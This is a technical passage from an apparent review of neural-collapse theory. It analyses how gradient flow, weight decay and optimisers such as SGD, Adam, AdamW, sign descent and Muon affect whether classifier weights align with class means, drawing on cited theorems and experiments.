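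In the three-class example with weights equal to means, the squared norms add up to 6, so the bound on the margin is 1.5, and the actual margin equals it. After the change of units, the margin is still 1.5, but the squared norms add up to 9.4, which raises the bound to 2.34. The stretched solution therefore achieves only 64% of the margin that its norms allow. An aligned solution with the same norms could have a larger margin and a lower loss.

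### Where gradient flow goes

Ji and colleagues then link the training path to a minimum-norm problem:

$$\min_{W,H}\ \frac12\|W\|_F^2+\frac12\|H\|_F^2\quad\text{such that}\quad (w_k-w_j)\cdot h\ge1$$

for every example h of class k and every wrong class j. This is the max-margin problem for fixed features, except that the features can now move too. They prove that once the cross-entropy, summed over all examples, is below log 2 ≈ 0.69, the direction of (W, H) can only settle at a stationary point of this problem. A stationary point is one that meets the first-order conditions for a minimum but may not be one.

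A summed loss below 0.69 guarantees that every example is classified correctly, but it is a much stricter condition than perfect training accuracy. For CIFAR10's 50,000 training images, the average loss must be below 0.000014. The theorem therefore describes the very late part of training.

The proof shows that a smooth version of the margin divided by the squared norm never decreases after that point, and that the loss falls at least as fast as a constant over t. The margin must then grow at least like log t, and by the bound above, so must the squared norms. The imbalance stays fixed, so it becomes negligible relative to the squared norms, as in the two-mode example. The stationary points are all exactly balanced, by the same algebra as for the penalised model.

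### Bad stationary points

A stationary point of the minimum-norm problem need not be a collapsed solution. Ji and colleagues describe a case with four classes and one training example each, where each class's weight vector equals its feature vector. The vectors are (1, −1, 0, 0) for class 1, (−1, 1, 0, 0) for class 2, (0, 0, 1, −1) for class 3 and (0, 0, −1, 1) for class 4, so the first pair is at right angles to the second. All four examples are classified correctly. The gradient is parallel to the parameters, so gradient descent lengthens them without changing their direction. The margin is 2, but vectors with the same norms could achieve 2.67.

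This point is a saddle. Suppose we add a small vector α(1, 1, 1, 1) to the weight vectors of classes 1 and 2, subtract it from those of classes 3 and 4, do the same to the features, and rescale everything to the original norms. The loss doesn't change to first order in α, but it falls to second order. At α = 1/2, the cosines between different classes are all −1/3, which gives the simplex frame for four classes. The margin rises to 2.67 and the average loss drops from 0.25 to 0.19.

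The weights equal the class means at the saddle and everywhere along this path, so escaping the saddle changes the shape of the frame while the alignment distance stays at 0.

Ji and colleagues prove that the collapsed solutions with equal norms are the only ones that minimise the loss for a given total norm. From any other point, some direction lowers the loss without changing the total norm. Like the proof for the penalised model, this one uses a spare feature dimension, and it needs p ≥ C. They conclude that gradient descent together with the loss function, rather than an explicit penalty or constraint, causes neural collapse.

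The theorems show which limits are possible and which is best, but not that training reaches the best one. Ji and colleagues rely on general results that gradient methods avoid saddles, but they acknowledge that plain gradient flow may get stuck at one, and that a guarantee would need randomness, such as the small batches of SGD.

### Following the whole path

Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Diagonalizing the Softmax*, prove convergence for a special set of starting points. Cross-entropy is difficult to analyze because the softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, usually changes the singular vectors of the score matrix throughout training. They avoid this by building the initial weights and features from a Hadamard matrix, a square table of +1 and −1 entries with orthogonal rows. Their version exists when the number of classes is a power of two. From such a start, the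 singular vectors stay fixed and training changes only the C−1 singular values $a_i$.

They prove that if all the $a_i$ start above zero, their shares of the total become equal in the limit, which gives the simplex frame. The proof shows that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between these shares and equal shares, a measure of how much they differ, never increases.

But the result explains little about how alignment arises. Each $a_i$ is the product of a weight singular value $\alpha_i$ and a feature singular value $\beta_i$, and gradient flow conserves $\alpha_i^2-\beta_i^2$. Garrod and colleagues set these differences to zero, arguing that a small initialization makes them nearly zero anyway. With zero differences and shared singular vectors, the weights are proportional to the class means from the start of training. The paper's definition of collapse also requires only that the weights form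 a simplex frame, not that they match the means. So the theorem shows that gradient flow makes an already aligned frame regular.

The analysis also shows that convergence can be slow. Each singular value grows in proportion to its own size, so a value that starts at zero stays there, and one that starts very small can take a long time to catch up. At the bad stationary point above, one of the three values is zero, the one for the mode that separates classes 1 and 2 from classes 3 and 4. In a run with eight classes, where four values started at 1 and three at 0.001, a common measure of distance from the simplex frame dipped briefly and then rose for the rest of the run, although it must eventually go to zero. The dynamics also slow down exponentially as the scores grow.

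Garrod and colleagues argue that ordinary training rarely shows this because small random starts avoid it. They prove that the score matrix moves toward the simplex pattern early in training, and that the match improves with smaller starting values and more feature dimensions. In simulations with four classes, random starts also converged, but slowly.

### Real networks without weight decay

Ji and colleagues trained ResNet18 and VGG13 without weight decay on MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR10 and KMNIST, a dataset of handwritten Japanese characters. They used a learning rate of 0.01, a momentum of 0.3 and batches of 128. The measures of collapse generally fell during training, including the average distance between each class's weight vector and its mean after both were scaled to unit length. In some runs, such as those on FashionMNIST, the variation in the lengths of the weight vectors stayed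 low but didn't fall.

These runs show that alignment can increase without weight decay. Zhao and colleagues, however, trained for 200 epochs and found that weight decay was necessary to reduce the measures of collapse for every optimiser and setting they tried, though they concede that collapse might still appear without it in the limit of infinite training. They mention Ji and colleagues' result as a finding about the features model, although Ji and colleagues' paper also reports runs with real networks.

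The two groups also measure alignment differently. Without weight decay, SGD keeps the sum of the weight vectors at its initial value, because the cross-entropy gradients for each example add up to zero over the classes. Ji and colleagues subtract the average weight vector before they compare weights with class means, so this initial sum doesn't affect their measure. It does affect the alignment distance, and its effect shrinks only as the rest of the weights grow.

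### How long each route takes

The larger difference is how fast the weights align with the means. In the features model with five classes, ten examples per class and 20 features, Ji and colleagues ran gradient descent for 100,000 steps, and the distance between weights and means fell at a rate of about 1/log t. At this rate, the distance at step 100,000 would not halve until step 10 billion.

With weight decay, the imbalance shrinks by a factor of $e^{-2\eta\lambda}$ per step of plain SGD. At a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.1 and a decay $\lambda$ of 0.0005, it halves in about 7,000 steps, or 18 epochs on CIFAR10 with batches of 128. Over 350 epochs, with the learning rate cut tenfold after one third of training and again after two thirds, about 0.6% of the initial imbalance would remain.

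This can reconcile the two sets of findings. Gradient descent on cross-entropy may well align weights and means without weight decay if it runs long enough. Within a few hundred epochs, though, decay removes an imbalance that growth alone would barely reduce further. The estimate assumes the same decay on features and weights, which is true in the model but only approximately true in a network.

*Neural Mechanics* (2020) tests such exponential laws in real training. It derives how weight decay breaks the conservation laws of gradient flow and predicts that certain sums of weights shrink exponentially. In networks trained on Tiny ImageNet for 100 epochs, these sums followed smooth exponential curves that fell faster with stronger weight decay.

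Momentum shortens the time weight decay takes to remove the imbalance. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (Kim, 2026) studies grokking, where test accuracy improves long after the network has fitted the training data. In a linear model trained with momentum β, directions that don't affect the training predictions shrink only through weight decay, over about (1 − β)/(ηλ) steps. The grokking delay in a small network that learned modular addition followed the same scaling. An imbalance between weights and features doesn't affect the training scores either, so momentum should shorten its decay by the same factor. With a momentum of 0.9, the 10,000 steps would become about 1,000, or less than three epochs.

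Zhao and colleagues found a matching pattern across their SGD runs, where higher momentum went with stronger collapse whenever there was some weight decay. Two of their runs differed only in momentum, 0.7 against 0.9, and reached almost the same training loss but very different measures of collapse. However, Kim shows that momentum makes the imbalance shrink faster only if the decay is coupled, meaning it passes through the momentum along with the gradient. With decoupled decay, the imbalance would still take 10,000 steps to fall by a factor of e.

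## Does the choice of optimiser decide whether they align?

With plain SGD, coupled and decoupled weight decay amount to the same thing, and momentum only makes one faster than the other. With Adam they can lead to different solutions. Adam keeps a running average M of the gradient and a running average V of its square, separately for every weight, and updates

$$W \leftarrow W-\eta\,\frac{M}{\sqrt V}.$$

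Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its size, so every weight moves by roughly η per step, whether its gradient is large or small. With coupled decay, Adam adds λW to the gradient before this division. AdamW, the decoupled version, divides only the gradient and separately multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ.

Zhao and colleagues (ICLR 2026) tested whether this difference affects alignment. They trained two small image networks, ResNet9 and VGG9, on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR10, using SGD, Adam and Signum. Signum moves every weight by exactly η in the direction given by the sign of the averaged gradient. Each optimiser had a coupled and a decoupled version, with a W at the end of the decoupled version's name. For every combination of network, dataset and optimiser version, they tried three learning rates, six momentum values and six decay strengths, which gave 3,888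 runs of 200 epochs each. The analysis uses only the runs that reached 99% training accuracy, about 2,500 of them.

The table gives the alignment distances for ResNet9 on FashionMNIST, first with settings close to the 2020 recipe and then for the best run of each optimiser. The last column gives the length of the sum of all the weight vectors in the first set of runs. This length started at about 1.75.

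| Optimiser | Distance, 2020 recipe | Angle | Distance, best run | Sum of weight vectors, 2020 recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.35 | 20° | 0.13 | 0.0002 |
| SGDW | 0.80 | 47° | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Adam | 0.29 | 17° | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| AdamW | 0.78 | 46° | 0.49 | 5.33 |
| Signum | 0.58 | 34° | not listed | 0.78 |
| SignumW | 1.40 | 89° | not listed | 3,186 |

SignumW's 1.40 means no alignment at all: the distance fell by only 1.2% from its starting value, although the network fitted its training data.

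In the first column, decoupled decay looks bad for every optimiser, but the best runs of SGDW and AdamW differ. SGDW's best run used a decay of 0.05 instead of 0.0005 and reached 0.10, the lowest distance in the table. Zhao and colleagues tried decays up to 10 for AdamW, but its best run, at a decay of 5, only reached 0.49.

### The sum of the weight vectors

The last column of the table is the measure Zhao and colleagues call NC0. It is easier to analyse than the alignment distance, and it must go to zero relative to the size of the weights if self-duality holds. This is because the centred class means add up to zero, so if every weight vector is the same multiple of its centred class mean, the weight vectors add up to zero too. The paper derives this from self-duality and the simplex frame together, but self-duality is enough.

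We can also say how much misalignment a given sum causes. Let s be the sum of the weight vectors, and split each weight vector into the average s/C and a remainder. The average contributes nothing to $\sum_c w_c\cdot m_c$, because the class means cancel. But it does contribute to the size of W, and its share of the squared norm is

$$f^2=\frac{\|s\|^2}{C\,\|W\|_F^2}.$$

The cosine between weights and means is therefore at most $\sqrt{1-f^2}$. Weights that sum to zero need not align with the means, because a simplex frame rotated by 40 degrees also sums to zero.

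The bound depends on s relative to the size of the weights. Zhao and colleagues mostly track s without dividing by that size, and argue that collapse is impossible if s diverges. That isn't quite right, since the weights could grow faster than their sum. They also checked the normalised sum. With weight decay it showed the same trends, but without weight decay it no longer followed the other measures of collapse.

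SGD removes the sum at a rate that we can calculate exactly, because the data gradients cancel over the classes and only the decay changes s. With decoupled decay, every step gives

$$s_{t+1}=(1-\eta\lambda)\,s_t.$$

This holds for any network with a linear last layer. With coupled decay and momentum β, the recursion is

$$s_{t+1}=(1+\beta-\eta\lambda)\,s_t-\beta\,s_{t-1},$$

and the sum shrinks by a fraction of about ηλ/(1−β) per step. Zhao and colleagues describe both rates as increasing with momentum, but their own formula for the decoupled case contains no momentum.

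With the 2020 recipe's decay of 0.0005 and a learning rate that starts at 0.0679 and drops tenfold twice, the formula predicts that SGDW keeps 31% of the initial sum after 200 epochs, which matches the measured value. Coupled SGD with a momentum of 0.9 has ten times the decay rate, so the formula predicts that less than 0.001% remains. The measured value was 0.01%, and rounding errors probably explain the difference.

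This is why SGDW, whose decay was effectively ten times weaker, did so much worse than SGD under identical settings. It also explains part of the benefit of momentum in the SGD runs.

Across 399 runs of ResNet9 on FashionMNIST, a regression on NC0 explained 73% of the variation in the alignment distance. This supports using NC0 as an indicator of alignment, but much of the variation in these runs comes from the decay strength, which affects both quantities.

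### Why sign steps create a sum

Adam rescales each entry of the gradient separately, so it doesn't preserve the cancellation between classes. The effect is clearest if we switch off both running averages. Adam then becomes sign descent, which moves every weight by exactly η in the direction that lowers the loss.

Fix the features at a simplex frame with one example per class and as many feature dimensions as classes. The feature vector of class c is 1 − 1/C in coordinate c and −1/C everywhere else, up to scale. Start from W = 0, as Zhao and colleagues do. Each example then has the same probability q for every wrong class, and the gradient is proportional to

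$$q\,(J-C\,I).$$

For ten classes, the gradient's diagonal entries are −9q and all others are q. In each coordinate, gradient descent therefore raises the matching class's weight nine times as fast as it lowers each of the other nine, so the ten weights still sum to zero. Sign descent instead moves every weight by η. One weight in each coordinate goes up and nine go down, so their sum changes by −8η at each step.

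The weights are now a multiple of 2I − J, with 1 on the diagonal and −1 elsewhere. They still give every wrong class the same score, so the signs are the same at the next step and at every step after it. With decoupled decay this gives

$$W_t=\frac{1-(1-\eta\lambda)^t}{\lambda}\,(2I-J)\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{2I-J}{\lambda}.$$

To find the alignment distance, we compare 2I − J with the frame I − J/C. The sum of the products of their entries is 2(C−1), and their norms are C and $\sqrt{C-1}$. The cosine is

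$$\rho=\frac{2(C-1)}{C\sqrt{C-1}}=\frac{2\sqrt{C-1}}{C}.$$

With ten classes, ρ is 0.6 and the distance is 0.89, which corresponds to an angle of 53 degrees. With a hundred classes, ρ falls to 0.20 and the distance rises to 1.27.

The cosine does not depend on λ or t, so more decay or more training can't improve the alignment here. Decoupled decay only sets the norm that the weights reach. At a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 0.0005, they would need about two million steps to get close to their final norm, but their direction stays the same from the first step on.

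The paper misstates this result in two places. The theorem in the main text gives the limit of $\|s\|^2$ as $(C-2)^2/\lambda^2$, but the correct value is $C$ times larger. The formula is correct in the appendix, where the measure is defined with a factor of $1/C$. The overview table also swaps the paper's two results on sign descent. According to the theorems and their proofs, the sum vanishes with coupled decay but not with decoupled decay.

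### The misalignment is a shared vector

All of the misalignment in this example comes from the nonzero sum of the weight vectors. For ten classes, the average weight vector accounts for f² = 0.64 of the squared weights, so the bound on the cosine is $\sqrt{0.36}=0.6$, the value we found. If we subtract the average weight vector from every row, 2I − J becomes 2(I − J/C), and the alignment is perfect.

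Adding the same vector to every class's weights doesn't change the predictions or the cross-entropy. Under sign descent with decoupled decay, such a vector makes the weights fail self-duality as the 2020 paper defines it, but they would pass under a measure that centres them first.

The example also depends on the coordinates, because sign descent, unlike gradient descent, doesn't treat a rotated set of features in the same way as the original. Take the three-class triangle in two dimensions, with class means (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Sign descent from zero moves along (1, 0), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the signs again never change. The distance is 0.27, compared with 0.34 for the same frame in three coordinates. Centring the weights reduces 0.27 only to 0.07, so in some orientations the sign steps can slightly distort the frame as well as shift it.

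### Why coupled decay repairs it

With coupled decay, sign descent takes the sign of the gradient plus λW. Once the weights are large enough, the decay term can outweigh the gradient and flip the sign for some entries. Let the diagonal entries of W be a and the others −b. The size of the data gradient is (C−1)ψ on the diagonal and ψ elsewhere, where ψ shrinks as the scores grow. An entry keeps growing only while its gradient is larger than its decay:

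- a grows while (C−1)ψ > λa,
- b grows while ψ > λb.

At first a and b grow at the same speed, so W is a multiple of 2I − J, as before. Then b reaches its limit and shrinks as ψ falls, while a continues to grow. Training settles where λa = (C−1)ψ and λb = ψ. At that point a = (C−1)b, so the class weights sum to zero and W is a multiple of I − J/C, which is perfectly aligned with the class means.

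With ten classes, features of length 0.32 (the scale in the paper) and λ = 0.0005, a and b both rise to about 3.5. Then b falls to 1.16 and a rises to 10.5. At a learning rate of 0.001, this takes about 10,500 steps, or 22 epochs on FashionMNIST with batches of 128. The cosine stays at 0.6 for the first third of that time and then rises to 1.

Sign descent with coupled decay ends where gradient descent would, at the point where the gradient of the penalised loss is zero. At a fixed learning rate, the weights keep oscillating around that point by about η. Zhao and colleagues therefore prove that the sum vanishes only for a learning rate that decreases to zero. In their small experiment with a fully connected network, the sum rose and then fell with coupled sign descent, as predicted, and steadily approached a positive value with the decoupled version. Adam and AdamW followed the same patterns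 more smoothly.

### From Adam to AdamW in trained networks

The theorems cover sign descent on fixed features, so the evidence about Adam itself is experimental. In the most direct experiment, Zhao and colleagues combined coupled and decoupled weight decay in one optimiser. They trained ResNet9 on MNIST with a momentum of 0.9 and a total decay of 0.0005, and varied the coupled share from none (AdamW) to all (Adam). As the share increased, the alignment distance, the sum of the weight vectors and the deviation of the class means from a simplex frame all improved smoothly. The total decay was constant, so its nominal strength can't explain the trend.

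In AdamW, a weight decay of 0.0005 removes only 2% to 16% of an initial component of the weights over 200 epochs at the study's learning rates, which range from 0.001 to 0.01. In Adam, the same decay term is divided by $\sqrt V$, so late in training, when the data gradients are tiny, it can move a weight by nearly a full step of η. Interpolating between the two therefore changes how fast the decay acts as well as how it interacts with the gradient.

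The runs with stronger decay show that speed is only part of the explanation. In AdamW's best run, with a learning rate of 0.005 and a decay of 5, a contribution to the weights halves in about 28 steps at first. The initial sum disappeared almost at once, but the final sum was 8.09, well above the starting value. The normalised steps must have rebuilt the sum faster than the decay removed it, as in the worked example.

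Longer training didn't help either. Zhao and colleagues trained ResNet9 on FashionMNIST for 2,000 epochs with Adam and AdamW. With weight decay up to 0.05, AdamW reached 100% training accuracy by about epoch 700, so most of each run was in the terminal phase. The features collapsed further at some weight decay strengths, but the sum and the alignment distance barely changed.

Alignment is slow without decay. With SGD and no decay, the distance was still about 0.7 after 2,000 epochs, while the best run with decay reached 0.13 after only 200.

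Zhao and colleagues also trained the unconstrained features model directly, with 512 feature dimensions, ten classes and 10,000 examples. Among the runs that fitted all the labels, AdamW's sum and alignment distance were at least ten times those of Adam and of SGDW with momentum. This is useful evidence because the model has no architecture, its features are free, its classes are balanced, and an aligned solution certainly exists, yet AdamW didn't reach it. Adam did reach alignment, as it did in Zhu and colleagues' runs, which didn't include AdamW.

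### Collapsed features with misaligned weights

The four properties of neural collapse usually appear together, and Papyan and colleagues argued that the first two bring the others with them. Zhao and colleagues found runs where they come apart, which they call partial neural collapse. These are the best runs of each optimiser again, with the measures for the features added:

| Optimiser | Within-class variation | Deviation of means from simplex frame | Alignment distance |
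|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| SGDW | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Adam | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| AdamW | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.49 |

With AdamW, the features had collapsed as much as with any other optimiser, and the class means were the closest to a simplex frame, but the classifier weights were misaligned with those means. This doesn't contradict the theorems about fixed features, which concern the smallest or the max-margin weights, because AdamW doesn't necessarily reach either.

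The shared vector may account for most of the 0.49. If it accounts for all of it, the average weight vector holds 23% of the squared weights, and the centred weights match the class means. The singular values that Zhao and colleagues tracked are compatible with this. An aligned W must have one singular value of zero, because its rows sum to zero, but under AdamW the smallest singular value rose during training. They don't report an alignment distance for centred weights, though, so we can't tell how much of the misalignment would remain. That distance would be easy to measure on the trained networks, and it affects what "AdamW prevents alignment" means. If it fell to 0.1 after centring, AdamW would align the part of the weights that affects the predictions and leave a shared vector that doesn't affect them.

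The accuracy results fit that reading, since validation accuracy was nearly the same for every mixture of Adam and AdamW. MNIST is an easy dataset, so differences would be hard to see there, but a shared vector can't change accuracy on any dataset. The alignment distance is therefore a poor guide to how well a network generalises, at least when we compare optimisers. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (2025) argues more broadly that optimisers change the kind of solution a network reaches, not only how fast it gets there. Alignment is one example, though apparently one with little effect on accuracy.

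### The dispute over AdamW

Harun and colleagues trained VGG17, ResNet18 and a small vision transformer on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, for 100 epochs with AdamW and a weight decay of 0.05. Their three ordinary networks had self-duality values of 0.49, 0.59 and 0.60. Zhao and colleagues reject these values of around 0.5 as evidence of collapse.

AdamW's best alignment distance in Zhao and colleagues' table is also 0.49, and they describe the values as similarly misleading. But Harun and colleagues use the product measure, so their values can't be converted into an angle between weights and means. For the classifier 2I − J on a ten-class simplex frame, the product measure is 0 and the alignment distance is 0.89. A low product measure under AdamW is therefore compatible with everything Zhao and colleagues found.

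Harun and colleagues studied how the degree of collapse in different layers affects the detection of unfamiliar inputs and transfer to new tasks, rather than comparing optimisers. They treat lower values as stronger collapse and set no threshold. Their results don't show whether AdamW aligns weights with means. Zhao and colleagues' other objection, that the weight vectors must sum to zero, is better.

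*Comparing Classification and Feature Learning by Analyzing Their Loss Functions* reports a result that is harder to explain. On CIFAR-100, the measures of collapse approached zero with AdamW but not with SGD, the reverse of the pattern in Zhao and colleagues' runs. The product measure may again be part of the explanation, because it doesn't detect a shared vector, although Zhu and colleagues' test of $WW^T$ does.

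The networks also differ, because the paper scales every weight vector and every feature vector to length 1 before it computes the scores. For unit vectors with average a, the average squared distance from a is 1 − ‖a‖², so a larger shared vector means smaller differences between classes, and those differences determine the scores. Minimising the loss therefore favours removing the shared vector, which it doesn't when the weights can have any length. This would let AdamW find an aligned solution in normalised networks, but it doesn't explain why SGD did worse. The learning rate or the decay may have suited one optimiser better.

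### How far the result extends

The main grid contains only small convolutional networks and datasets with ten classes. Zhao and colleagues also trained a ResNet50 on ImageNet for 90 epochs with Adam and AdamW, and AdamW again fell short of full collapse. But the weight decay in those runs was at most 0.001, which is very weak for AdamW; Harun and colleagues used 0.05. The ImageNet runs are therefore weaker evidence than the runs on small datasets, where the decay went up to 10.

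The evidence for transformers is even more limited. In a small vision transformer on CIFAR10, the alignment distance fell and then rose as weight decay increased, with both Adam and AdamW. The analysis included every run with at least 50% training accuracy, so some networks were far from the terminal phase. Zhao and colleagues say that the results largely confirm their findings, but the transformer results lack the clear difference between coupled and decoupled decay seen in the convolutional networks.

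### Each optimiser has its own margin

Some of these differences appear even without weight decay. *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification* (Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis, 2025) studies a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy on fixed, separable features. Gradient descent maximises the margin for a given Frobenius norm of W. The paper proves that sign descent, and Adam without its small stability constant, maximise the margin for a given largest absolute entry of W. Spectral descent, an idealised form of the optimiser Muon, maximises it for a given spectral norm (the largest singular value of W).

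For a simplex frame we can compare the candidates directly. Take ten classes with the features from the sign-descent example, and divide the margin of each classifier by each norm:

| Classifier | Margin / Frobenius norm | Margin / largest entry | Margin / spectral norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned, I − J/10 | 0.33 | 1.11 | 1 |
| Sign descent, 2I − J | 0.20 | 2 | 0.25 |

Among classifiers W whose entries are at most 1 in absolute value, 2I − J is the only one that reaches the largest possible margin, 2. The gaps between correct and wrong scores, summed over all pairs of classes, equal $C\sum_c w_c\cdot m_c$. This sum is largest when every entry of W is 1 or −1, with the same sign as the matching entry of the class means, which gives 2I − J. The weights that sign descent finds on collapsed features therefore maximise the margin under this limit on the entries, and decoupled decay doesn't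 change that problem.

When Fan and colleagues trained with Adam and its usual stability constant, the classifier first moved toward the margin for the largest entry. Once the gradients were small compared with the constant, it shifted toward the ordinary margin. On a simplex frame, this shift would eventually bring the weights back toward alignment, but the researchers say that reaching this stage takes an unrealistic amount of training.

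### Muon

Muon has become a popular alternative to Adam for the large matrices inside networks, but Zhao and colleagues list it among the optimisers whose effect on neural collapse is still largely unexplored. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) uses a simple model of Muon's update on a linear classifier. In this model, which omits momentum, Muon keeps the gradient's singular vectors and sets all its nonzero singular values to 1.

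When the features are fixed and the class means form a simplex frame, the gradient is a multiple of $M^T$, whose nonzero singular values are equal. Muon's step is therefore also a multiple of $M^T$, so weights that start at zero are aligned from the first step. Rotating the features doesn't change this, unlike with sign descent.

For the stretched three-class means with singular values 2 and 1, Muon's steps all have the same direction, and the two nonzero singular values of W stay equal. The cosine is then

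$$\rho=\frac{2+1}{\sqrt{5}\,\sqrt{2}}=0.95,$$

a distance of 0.32. Gradient descent on the same means ends at the pseudo-inverse, with a distance of 0.63. So if the features haven't quite formed a simplex frame, this idealised Muon should leave the weights closer to the class means than gradient descent would. This is a prediction about fixed features and exact updates. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026) studies conditions under which Muon loses its preference for the spectral margin, in classification with two classes. On a simplex frame, such a switch wouldn't matter for alignment, since the aligned classifier is optimal for both norms.

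Muon often doesn't train the classifier. *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (2026) describes the standard setup, in which Muon updates the hidden matrices and AdamW updates the embeddings and the output layer. The classifier weights of such a network would therefore still be subject to AdamW's shared vector, whatever Muon does to the features. In the paper's experiments on modular addition, networks trained with Muon learned to generalise sooner than those trained with AdamW, but all nine configurations later lost the ability. The "collapse" in the title is this loss, not neural collapse, so the paper doesn't settle whether the weights and class means align. A test would have to measure the alignment distance, with and without centring, while switching only the output layer between AdamW and Muon.

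## Do the explanations hold when the features come from a real network?

The theorems so far either fix the features or the classifier weights, or let training place each example's feature vector anywhere. In a real network, the same parameters compute the features of every example. A training step that changes one example's features also changes those of the others, so some arrangements may be hard to reach.

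### What shared parameters change

In the unconstrained features model, gradient flow moves an example's feature vector only in response to the error on that example. In a network, the feature vector $h_i$ of example i changes at the rate

$$\frac{dh_i}{dt}=-\sum_j \Theta(x_i,x_j)\,W^Tg_j,$$

where $g_j$ holds the derivatives of the loss with respect to the scores of example j. Each $\Theta(x_i,x_j)$ is a p × p matrix that measures how strongly a training step on example j moves the features of example i. Its entry in row k and column l is the dot product of two gradients, that of feature k at $x_i$ and that of feature l at $x_j$, over all parameters below the last layer. This is the part of the neural tangent kernel that belongs to the features.

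To keep the algebra short, suppose that the kernel treats all p features alike, so that $\Theta(x_i,x_j)=K_{ij}I$ for some N × N matrix K. The features model is the case K = I. Without weight decay, gradient flow becomes

$$\frac{dW}{dt}=-GH^T,\qquad \frac{dH}{dt}=-W^TGK.$$

The balance matrix is no longer constant. But if K itself doesn't change, the same cancellation conserves

$$W^TW-HK^{-1}H^T.$$

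Even if this quantity is zero, the weights match $HK^{-1}H^T$ rather than $HH^T$, so alignment can fail when the network moves some examples more easily than others. For example, suppose there are three classes with one example each, zero global mean and squared error, and the features of class 1 move four times as fast as the rest. The alignment distance at zero loss is then 0.17, or 10 degrees. The misalignment is small because the kernel enters the singular values of W only through a fourth root.

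### A kernel with a block structure

Seleznova, Weitzner and colleagues (2023), in *Neural (Tangent Kernel) Collapse*, study a kernel K that has only three values, which are the same across all classes: $\kappa_d$ for an example with itself, $\kappa_c$ for two examples of the same class, and a smaller $\kappa_n$ for examples of different classes. They chose this form because the kernels of trained networks, such as a ResNet20 trained on MNIST, have clear blocks along the diagonal.

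For balanced classes and squared error, they derive a conserved matrix E, which is the quantity above divided by n, with the block kernel inserted. They prove that if E and the global mean of the features are both zero, the network reaches full neural collapse, including the alignment of classifier weights with class means.

1. The scatter of the features within classes shrinks at a rate set by $W^TW$. If E is zero, $W^TW$ is at least as large as a positive multiple of the scatter's own second moment, so the scatter can't stop shrinking before it reaches zero.
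2. The error goes to zero, which makes the scores at the class means $WM=I-J/C$.
3. What is left of E = 0 is $W^TW=(n/\mu)MM^T$, with $\mu=\kappa_d-\kappa_c+n(\kappa_c-\kappa_n)$. Since the scores are symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, this forces $W=\sqrt{n/\mu}\,M^T$.

The proof also works if $W^TW$ is only proportional to E's feature terms. Seleznova and colleagues call this weaker condition necessary for collapse, which is true almost by definition because any collapsed, self-dual network satisfies it.

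The experiments used VGG, ResNet20 and DenseNet40 networks trained on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR10 for 400 epochs, with three kinds of initialisation and learning rates from 0.0001 to 1.8. Some networks did not collapse, though they fitted the training data and had test accuracy comparable to those that did. The proportionality condition held only in the networks that collapsed. This is weaker support than it sounds, because collapse implies the condition. The runs also used momentum and a weight decay of 0.0005, which the theorem does not include, and E is not conserved under weight decay. The experiments therefore show how the final states differ, but not that the initial value of E decides the outcome.

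If the global mean isn't zero, the biases can settle at other values. Seleznova and colleagues show that the centred class means can then still form a simplex frame while self-duality fails. Solving their equations for equal biases gives M as an exact multiple of the centred weights, so the whole misalignment is again a vector shared by all classes, as in the AdamW example. Seleznova and colleagues suggest that normalisation layers matter for collapse because they keep the global mean near zero.

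The assumptions about the kernel are strong. Real kernel values vary a lot within a block, as Seleznova and colleagues acknowledge, and the conservation law needs the three values to stay constant. The blocks also form during training, so the law can apply only from some later time, when earlier training has already set E. Seleznova and colleagues also assume that the kernel of the network's outputs has no cross terms between classes. This can't hold exactly in a collapsed network, because the cross term for classes k and l is proportional to $w_k\cdot w_l$, which is negative in a simplex frame. The alignment result uses only the feature kernel, so this conflict doesn't affect it.

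### Linear layers before the classifier

We can avoid assumptions about the kernel by changing the architecture. *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse* studies networks that end in two or more linear layers. If W and V are the last two weight matrices, their balance matrix is $W^TW-VV^T$. It contains only trainable weights with the same weight decay, so under gradient flow it shrinks exponentially, whatever the layers below compute.

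Suppose balance is exact, the network has no biases, and it fits the labels perfectly, so WH = Y. The features are V times the output of the layer below, so they lie in the column space of V, which equals the row space of W because of balance. The only features in that space that give the right scores are $H=W^{\dagger}Y$. Every example of a class therefore has the same feature vector, a column of the pseudo-inverse of W.

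As in the case of fixed features, the pseudo-inverse lines up with $W^T$ only if the nonzero singular values of W are equal. More linear layers bring them closer together. If L linear layers are all balanced, their product has the singular values of W raised to the power L. The ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of W, its condition number, is then the L-th root of the ratio for the product. The table takes a ratio of 10 for the product, with ten classes and 50,000 examples:

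| Linear layers at the end | Condition number of W | Average cosine guaranteed by the theorem | Lowest possible cosine between the whole matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.16 | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 1.58 | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 1.26 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 1.12 | 0.80 | 0.99 |

The last column follows from the pseudo-inverse formula and shows that the theorem's bound is loose. Both columns compare weights with uncentred features. The class means in this theorem approach orthogonal vectors, so a shared vector in the weights would keep the alignment distance above zero, as in the features model with squared error and no bias.

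Gradient descent with weight decay provably reaches the balance and the close fit, but under conditions that ordinary networks don't meet. The first layer needs at least as many neurons as there are training examples (50,000 for CIFAR10), and no later layer can be wider than the one before it. The slope of the activation function must stay above a positive constant, which rules out ReLU. The weights must also start small in the second layer and large elsewhere.

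These conditions guarantee only that the features collapse within each class. For alignment, the linear layers must also be well conditioned. The paper proves that they are for networks close to the global optimum of the penalised squared error, and for networks that nearly fit the data and remain stable at a large learning rate. In its experiments with fully connected networks and ResNets, the last linear layers were balanced at the end of training, and the class means became closer to orthogonal as the number of linear layers grew. Most classifiers have only one linear layer at the end, so the argument from balance, which needs two weight matrices, does not apply to them.

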